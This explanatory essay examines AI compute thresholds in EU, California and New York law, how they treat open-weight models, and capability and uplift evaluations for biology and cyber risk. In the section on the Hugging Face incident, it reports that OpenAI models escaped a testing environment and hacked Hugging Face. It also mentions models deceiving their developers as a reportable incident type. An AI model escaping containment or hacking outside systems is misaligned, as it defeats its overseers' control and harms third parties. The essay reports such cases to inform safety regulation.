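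The multiplier m may not have a single value, because it can change with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP are a long extrapolation.

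### Why the multiplier requires a test

Analysts can calculate raw compute from a training plan or from the hardware used. To measure the multiplier that converts it to effective compute, they have to train models with the old and new methods, or find existing ones, and compare how much compute each needed to reach the same score.

DeepSeek's efficiency advantage over Meta depends on the test used to measure it. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B have nearly the same score on MMLU, so by that measure DeepSeek's method was about 11.5 times as efficient as Meta's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 16 points higher on MATH-500, so its multiplier for mathematics must be larger. If efficiency triples each year, the five months between the two releases would account for a factor of only 1.6. Most of the gap must have come from differences between the two companies' methods and data, which a yearly average doesn't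 reflect.

Heim and Koessler say effective compute is only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure used to calculate it. If that measure is prediction error, the result is easy to reproduce but gives little indication of a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking. If the measure is a test of dangerous abilities, effective compute has all the difficulties of such testing. Effective compute is also available later than raw compute and is harder for outsiders to check. They advise regulators not to use it yet.

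Developers are better placed to estimate effective compute, because they can compare training methods on their own small models. Heim and Koessler cite the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of how companies can use effective compute to decide when to test a model. Suppose a policy requires new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the last model tested used 10²⁵ FLOP. The next tests are due at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the training method is unchanged, or at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the new method is twice as efficient. A rough estimate of efficiency is adequate for this purpose, because an error only makes the tests somewhat early or late.

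### What the count leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, but developers have many other ways to improve a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four of them: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model, and using extra computation when the model runs.

Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of pretraining compute. They derive this threshold from the random variation in a model's prediction error, which is around 1%, so an improvement of 2% is large enough to be confident that it is real. By the scaling law they use, that improvement takes 14.4% more compute. They chose the threshold to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning, and it would spare regulators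 from tracking tens of thousands of modified models.

But a small amount of fine-tuning can matter a lot. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A 1% increase in the compute count would not reflect a change that large. Determining how much each operation contributes is harder than deciding which operations to count.

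Heim and Koessler prefer to count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning has used so little compute in comparison. That reason has weakened with the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training program reinforces the ones that score well. Each token of an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter to generate and six more to learn from. The formula leaves out these operations if D covers only pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on this later stage of training, with a smaller model. Epoch AI also says that reasoning models were as big an advance as the transformer on some tests.

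Distillation causes a different problem, because much of the compute behind a distilled model went into training its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest assuming that distillation and similar kinds of reuse reduce training compute by up to ten times, and lowering the threshold accordingly. The tenfold figure is rough. Some of the examples behind it compare model sizes rather than training compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure savings. A rule could avoid that figure by covering every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, but the developer of an open model may have used a closed teacher whose training compute is secret.

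Training compute can also leave out the large amount of computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. Suppose a dense teacher with 405 billion parameters writes one trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the text takes 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion, or 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This is about 17 times the 4.8 × 10²² FLOP used to train the student, but it isn't counted. Including it would describe the student's origins more fully, but if ten developers used the same text, each would have to report the same computation.

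Model expansion adds new parameters to a trained network, which then learns faster than a network of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%. A compute count that starts at the expansion omits the original training run, and even a count that includes both runs is lower than the compute needed to train the same model from scratch.

The largest omission may be inference compute, which a model can use to write out a long chain of reasoning or to produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each request can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP per request, but with 10¹⁴ it could perform like a model trained with 10²⁶. General abilities then tend to level off, but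 mathematics and programming can keep improving with much more inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also predicts limits, and describes a model at the level of GPT-4 as unlikely to make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute.

A threshold that included inference would depend on how people used a model as well as on how the developer trained it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds ignore inference, but still considers them useful for an initial screen. This omission is especially a problem for open-weight models, because a company offering a closed model can limit the computation used for each request, while anyone running a downloaded model can use as much as they can pay for.

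## Compute thresholds in law and how they sort open models

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models carry the heaviest legal duties. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in the two states. The laws require developers of models above the threshold to test, document or report, but none forbids them to publish the weights. The laws differ on who owes these duties once someone else has modified a published model.

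### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Nearly every important open language model meets these criteria.

The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model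 against theft.

Some of these duties fit published weights poorly. A developer can't report an incident it never hears about because it happened on a private machine, and guarding weights against theft makes little sense once they are public. Testing before release is therefore the most useful duty. The Act's preamble similarly states that early notification is especially important for open-source models because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

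Open-source developers get a partial exemption for models below the compute threshold. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies building on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. Models above the threshold get no exemption. The exemption also requires a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so publishing the weights isn't enough. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's guidelines rule out restrictions of that kind. Llama 3.1 405B therefore fails to qualify because of both its license and its training compute.

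The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. An annex lists what it should consider. The number of parameters comes first, and other factors include test results, the size of the training data and the number of business users. This power lets the Act cover capable models that were trained efficiently, with little compute. But someone has to notice the model first. If officials notice it only after its weights are public, designation can add duties for the developer but can't recall the copies.

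According to the preamble, the EU count includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The usual formula omits the last two. Including them would rarely bring a small model over the threshold. A dense teacher model with 405 billion parameters would have to generate about 12 trillion tokens to use 10²⁵ FLOP on generation alone.

### Who answers for a modified model

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so a law has to define when the person who does so becomes responsible for the result. The Commission's guidelines set the cutoff at one third of the original model's training compute. Someone who uses more than that counts as the provider of a new model, with duties limited to the modification. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is instead one third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model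 with systemic risk.

One third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Ordinary fine-tuning at 1% of the original compute would take 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so a person who trains away the model's refusals stays far below the one-third threshold. This spares thousands of harmless projects, and people who want to misuse a model would be unlikely to register with the Commission anyway. However, it leaves the original developer as the only party likely to examine what the model can do after fine-tuning.

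California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definitions on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes in that total. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, so someone who adds a little training to another company's frontier model seems to fall outside the definition.

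The two definitions, read literally, leave a gap for open-weight models. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The model's total training compute now exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither company used that much itself. The table compares the EU and California rules in this case and three others.

| Original training | Added by a second developer | Covered by the EU's systemic-risk duties | Covered by SB 53 |
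|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 3.8 × 10²³ | Original developer | Neither |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | Original developer | Neither |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Both | Neither |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Both | Second developer |

The EU rule does better in the middle two cases mainly because its compute threshold is lower. Developers have little reason to build a business around the gap in California's definitions, but the gap could still matter because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of training compute, and open weights let one company do the pretraining and another do the rest of the training.

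### California, New York and earlier federal rules

SB 53 also has a revenue test. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the California Assembly (2025) bill analysis, large developers must publish a transparency report for each model they release and a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers that meet only the compute test must provide a higher-level transparency report.

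The law doesn't require any particular safety test. A developer has to explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk, so a company could comply by publishing an unimpressive explanation with the weights. Outsiders can criticize that explanation before they build on the model, but compliance doesn't mean the release has been judged safe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and a $500 million revenue test. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in compute, including some of the small, capable models that a FLOP threshold misses. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two laws with one from Illinois as legislation built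 around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The 10²⁶ threshold is older than any of these state laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it as the interim trigger for reporting to the federal government and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 53 has no separate threshold for biological models, so its definition excludes those below 10²⁶, whatever they can do.

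A federal export rule of January 2025 also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted all models with published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because anyone could already download a more powerful one. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### Which open models the lines catch

Among open-weight models whose training compute is known or easy to estimate, one exceeds the EU threshold and none exceeds the state threshold.

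| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold | Share of the state threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 67% | 6.7% |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 1.7% |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% | 0.7% |

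Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU compute threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it, although V3 did about as well or better in DeepSeek's comparison. The Commission could designate V3 individually, but the compute-based presumption would not have drawn attention to it.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP seems likely to cover far more models over time, counting both open and closed ones. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (90% confidence intervals). They also forecast that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year.

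Like Hooker's yearly ranking, a moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady. The drawback for open weights is that a model that falls out of the top group can still help an attacker as much as it could the year before. The regulator would also overlook the newest open models simply because closed ones had grown faster.

Forecasts like these also depend on outside estimates of leading companies' compute use. Anthropic has since said that outsiders generally overestimate its compute use, which makes the counts above 10²⁶ less reliable than their confidence intervals suggest.

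### Harm from models far below the lines

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Prateek Puri argues that compute rules leave a serious gap for small models. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and measured performance as the average of six tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that had passed a given average score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes, the point below which a quarter of them fell.

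The model size needed to reach an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the other four levels Puri examined, from 30% to 50%, and the trend was similar on each test separately. The best score on the leaderboard was only 52%, so this is evidence about ordinary open models, not frontier ones. Puri acknowledges that developers may also have tuned their models to the tests, which would explain part of the apparent shrinkage.

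The other half of the study estimates the hardware a malicious campaign would need. Puri started from real cases, including automated posting around the Brexit referendum and a business email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars, and broke each into jobs for AI models, such as writing posts, making images or cloning a voice. Puri measured the computing each job took on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017, then varied uncertain details like the length of a post or the resolution of an image to get a range.

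One V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of the resulting ranges. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would cover the highest estimates for every campaign. The Brexit example involved roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts, a small workload for a language model.

Puri defines "low-compute" models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the study is about small models and cheap hardware and doesn't measure training compute directly. But a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU line of 10²⁵ FLOP, several times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, so Puri is right that models of this kind fall below it.

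The weak point is the simulation's assumption that a model under 30 billion parameters can run a successful campaign, which Puri concedes is "not yet totally proven". The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. In one experiment Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people identified faked faces only about 60% of the time. Neither result shows that a whole fraud or disinformation campaign would work, since that also takes accounts, targets and a way to avoid detection.

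Puri argues that lowering the limits wouldn't fix the problem, because legitimate work needs more computing than the campaigns do. Puri measured five ordinary uses the same way, including predicting protein structures and transcribing calls, and all five needed more. One academic biology experiment used enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of fake posts, images or words of cloned speech. This is a strong argument against restricting access to chips to stop such campaigns. It is less relevant to training thresholds, which apply to a model's developer and not to everyone who runs the model.

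SB 53 was also never meant to address most of these harms. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes an ordinary voice-cloning fraud, no matter how many people suffer similar ones. But the California Legislature accepted in the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. Puri's trend is a reason to expect this to happen sooner.

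### The dispute over 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some were well below 10²⁶ FLOP, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects abilities to improve faster as AI does more of the work of finding such algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

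AI companies usually keep these figures secret, and the disclosure is the most direct evidence yet that 10²⁶ no longer marks the frontier. But McCandlish said "most" models without giving a figure for each, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim. It also makes Anthropic look good, since it implies that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. However, the claim invites stricter regulation of Anthropic's own products, which makes exaggeration less likely.

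A single model above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53, so the law may still cover Anthropic. But the law requires per-model reports only for frontier models. A fully covered company might therefore not have to report on its strongest release, if it trained that model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

Anthropic described a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish said this proposal might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because of Anthropic's efficiency, and called that reasonable. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

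Better training methods would soon cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold. If training efficiency triples every year, the cut offsets about two years of progress. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, it offsets one. Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶ in October 2023, and three years of tripling would bring the equivalent threshold down to 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is lower than Anthropic's proposal. DeepSeek-V3 would be just below the 3.7 × 10²⁴ threshold.

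David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that the threshold would cover smaller firms and independent developers, who could bear the cost of compliance less easily than rich laboratories. The article puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

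Sacks's objection holds for a 10²⁵ threshold on its own, because at the rates Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of that size costs about $7 million in computing, which a well-funded start-up could afford. But Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers, which answers most of the objection. The EconoTimes article omits this limit. McCandlish's disclosure also makes the comparison with 10²⁷ doubtful. If models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold.

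Sacks's worry would still apply if legislators later lowered the size limit, or defined "large" so broadly that it included firms with little money to spare. People concerned about open weights have the opposite worry, that the size limit would exempt small companies' models from the new threshold altogether. A small company can't take back a published model any more than a large one can.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's reviews

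In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI then asked the state to toughen a law it had once opposed. McCandlish used the hack as an example of what the old 10²⁶ compute threshold misses. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the incident out of scope, and attributed this finding to a California review.

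In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's explanation that the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase could refer to something other than compute. The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a company loses control of a model. The other is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody might not fit any of these categories, whatever the model's training compute.

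The proposed lower compute threshold would have helped if the model was below 10²⁶ operations. But if the obstacle was the definition of an incident, California could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and still receive no report the next time. The case is also weak evidence about open-weight releases, because the models belonged to OpenAI, which could stop them.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents working to defeat security protocols among the reasons for the review. The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on November 18, and this is probably the review McCandlish had in mind. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's main proposals. The state would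 set "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

If "all AI companies" is taken literally, the compute threshold would matter much less for the basic duties. The testing proposal would suit open-weight models well, because independent testers could examine a model before anyone downloaded it. The emergency shutdown proposal would not suit them, because developers cannot switch off downloaded copies. A strict shutdown requirement would either prohibit open releases of the models it covered or need an exception for them.

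By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must separately review SB 53's definitions and recommend whether to change them. The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of outside groups, including the open-source community. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply.

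These instructions favor compute over capability tests, but they also show that compute is already hard to verify under the present definition. Outsiders overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs until the company corrected their estimates.

### Would abandoning compute lines hurt start-ups?

Transformer gives the main practical argument for keeping these thresholds. If regulators dropped them and measured dangerous abilities directly, every new model would need slow, expensive tests. The largest companies could pay for these, but many start-ups could not, and thousands of the tests would be on models that obviously posed no serious risk.

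A law can spare small companies from full evaluations without using a compute threshold. SB 53, for example, already has a revenue test that exempts them from its heaviest duties. If California removed the compute threshold and kept the revenue test, the new burden would fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train models below that threshold, such as a bank or a retailer. This might be wasteful, but it wouldn't bankrupt start-ups.

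Legislators can also filter by spending. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that has no compute threshold. It covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so V3 would narrowly exceed the single-model threshold, although it used only a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold. The bill's coverage of DeepSeek would then depend on the company's total spending, which is much harder for an outsider to establish.

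Revenue and spending tests exempt start-ups regardless of what they publish, so they are poor screens for open weights. A cheap capability test would be a better screen. Suppose a full evaluation costs $200,000 and a short automated test costs $5,000. Fully evaluating all 1,000 releases in the earlier example would cost $200 million. Giving every model the short test, then fully evaluating the 159 flagged by the more cautious cut-off, would cost $36.8 million, and the other 841 developers would pay only $5,000 each. The prices are invented, but the saving doesn't depend much on their exact values as long as the short test is far cheaper.

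Only the few start-ups that train a capable model from scratch and intend to publish it would need to test it. Most start-ups fine-tune a model that someone else trained, and a rule like the EU's one-third threshold would exempt them. A test costing several thousand dollars would add little to the cost of such a project, though the total would rise quickly if a regulator required a new test after every minor update.

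Transformer's argument is more persuasive for duties that begin before training, when there is no model to test. By the time a developer is ready to publish weights, the model is finished, and a regulator no longer has to infer its abilities from the compute used to train it.

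## Capability test scores

Capability tests measure how many of the tasks that worry testers a finished model can complete. They range from a multiple-choice exam to an eight-week laboratory trial, and the same models can get alarming scores on the exam but provide little help in the trial.

### Four kinds of test

A general capability index combines the results of many tests into one number. The simplest kind is an average, like the one Puri used to compare 5,000 open models. More careful versions also account for the difficulty of each task. Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), use this method to measure cyber skills in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On their scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that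 solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points. A general index indicates harm only indirectly, because many of the skills it measures, such as mathematics, have little direct connection with weapons or hacking.

Knowledge tests in hazardous domains ask about subjects that would help someone cause serious harm, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. WMDP-Chem, for example, has 408 four-choice chemistry questions, so guessing gives 25%. The open-weight models in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 59% and 78%. The experts who wrote the questions left out anything too sensitive to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model knows a lot of weapons-related chemistry, which is still far from being able to guide someone through making a weapon.

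Tests of practical performance give the model a job and the tools to do it. In one task from ABC-Bench, a set of biology tests from the biosecurity group SecureBio, an AI agent divides a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could order and reassemble. Software then checks the design. Testers report the share of jobs completed or the number of steps reached. These tests more closely resemble harmful use, but nobody makes the DNA in the ABC-Bench task, so a design that passes the software check could still fail in a laboratory.

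Uplift trials measure how much an AI model helps people perform a task. Researchers usually give one group a model and another group only the internet, then calculate the difference or ratio between the groups' success rates. Since researchers also use "uplift" for ordinary gains in productivity, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating which system helped which people to do what, and compared with what.

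Uplift trials come closest to measuring real harm, but even a large uplift would not raise the risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future study found a fivefold uplift in laboratory work.

### A virology test and a simulated network attack

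The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and the diagnosis of failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 107 of which don't need images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text questions.

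Reflection AI gave the text questions to 13 open-weight models, three times each. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%. Reflection's own Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 52%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 50.5%. With only 107 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The order of these five models is therefore uncertain, but their lead over the experts is much larger than the margin of error.

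AISI tests cyber skills with The Last Ones, the 32-step exercise that Anterola and colleagues drew on. It simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and works until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens.

In a simulated network attack, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models, all closed, averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. A well-defended network would be harder, since the simulated one has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers deliberately included.

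The average number of steps also doesn't show why a model stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a model may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters for an open release because other people might fix a planning problem with better software around the model.

### Does general ability predict hazardous ability?

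If scores in hazardous domains followed general ability, a regulator could use a general index and skip the specialized tests. METR (2026), an AI testing group, observes that many test scores appear highly correlated across domains. This is probably right when the models range from very weak to very strong, because a model that can't follow a long question will do badly on every test. But the open models near the top are much harder to separate. Beam's results show how far one model's position can move between biology tests.

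| Test | Subject | Beam's score | Best score | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |
| VCT, text questions | Virology methods | 52.0% | 56.4% | Tied for 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with dangerous pathogens | 61.0% | 61.0% | 1st |
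| ABC-Bench fragment design | Planning DNA fragments | 82.1% | 100% | 11th |

Beam had the highest score on the test about the most dangerous organisms, but a regulator going by the two general biology tests would have put it in the middle of the group. Some of this difference in rank is noise, since the pathogen test has 100 questions and only one percentage point separated the top five models. But noise can't easily explain why a model that knows so much about pathogens came eleventh at designing DNA fragments, so knowledge and practical skill seem to be partly separate.

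AISI's cyber results also differ between tests. On 70 short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On the long network attack, it did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. A general index is a reasonable way to set aside models that are far behind, but a poor way to choose between two models with similar scores.

### What people achieved with the models

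Two trials of people with little biology experience, one on computers and one in a laboratory, produced very different results even though they used much the same AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts.

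In most of the tests, however, the best AI model alone outscored the novices using AI, so the novices were getting only part of what the models could do. On the molecular biology test, for example, the model alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial. The research organization Active Site recruited 153 novices and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked on five tasks modeled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. No one taught them the techniques. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI with the developers' misuse filters turned off.

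Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

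So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a modest effect. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But a 3.5-fold gain, like the one on the computer tests, looks unlikely because it is above the top of the 95% range.

Some of the gap comes from the nature of laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice may not know enough to notice. Someone with laboratory training could catch those mistakes, so the result may not apply to the people most likely to succeed at misuse.

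In the largest trial, Amazon had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers counted an uplift as material if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

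Only the radiological plans met that standard. Experts judged the model's instructions to be at expert level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, so a test of instruction quality would not have distinguished the domain with material uplift from the one without. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and follow-up tests found no material uplift, but a developer publishing weights could use only the retraining.

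Reflection AI's trial was much smaller. Ten people had access to Beam and ten to Kimi K3, with five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are some evidence for this, but the trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped.

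All these results go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since written that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is a company's judgment and isn't about novices, but it is a good reason not to assume a 2026 model is safe to release just because novices failed in 2025. A high score on a biology test is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it is a poor estimate of how much the model would help someone.

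### Errors that nobody intends

Scores can be wrong even when no one manipulates the test, for example because its questions have leaked. Zhang and colleagues cut short their work on a general test, Humanity's Last Exam, after a few participants found its questions posted in full online. A model trained on the same web pages could have memorized the answers. A test can also be easier than it looks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can pass some tests on genetic sequences by using simple features such as sequence length, with little understanding of biology.

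Tests also become saturated, meaning so many models do well that the scores no longer separate them. Eleven of Reflection's 13 models solved every fragment design problem at least once in three attempts. Comparisons with experts have the same problem. According to METR, companies could until recently use scores below expert level to help rule out risks in biology. All 13 of these open models now beat the expert reference score on the pathogen test. A release limit set at expert level would flag all of them, so it would not help in deciding which to examine first.

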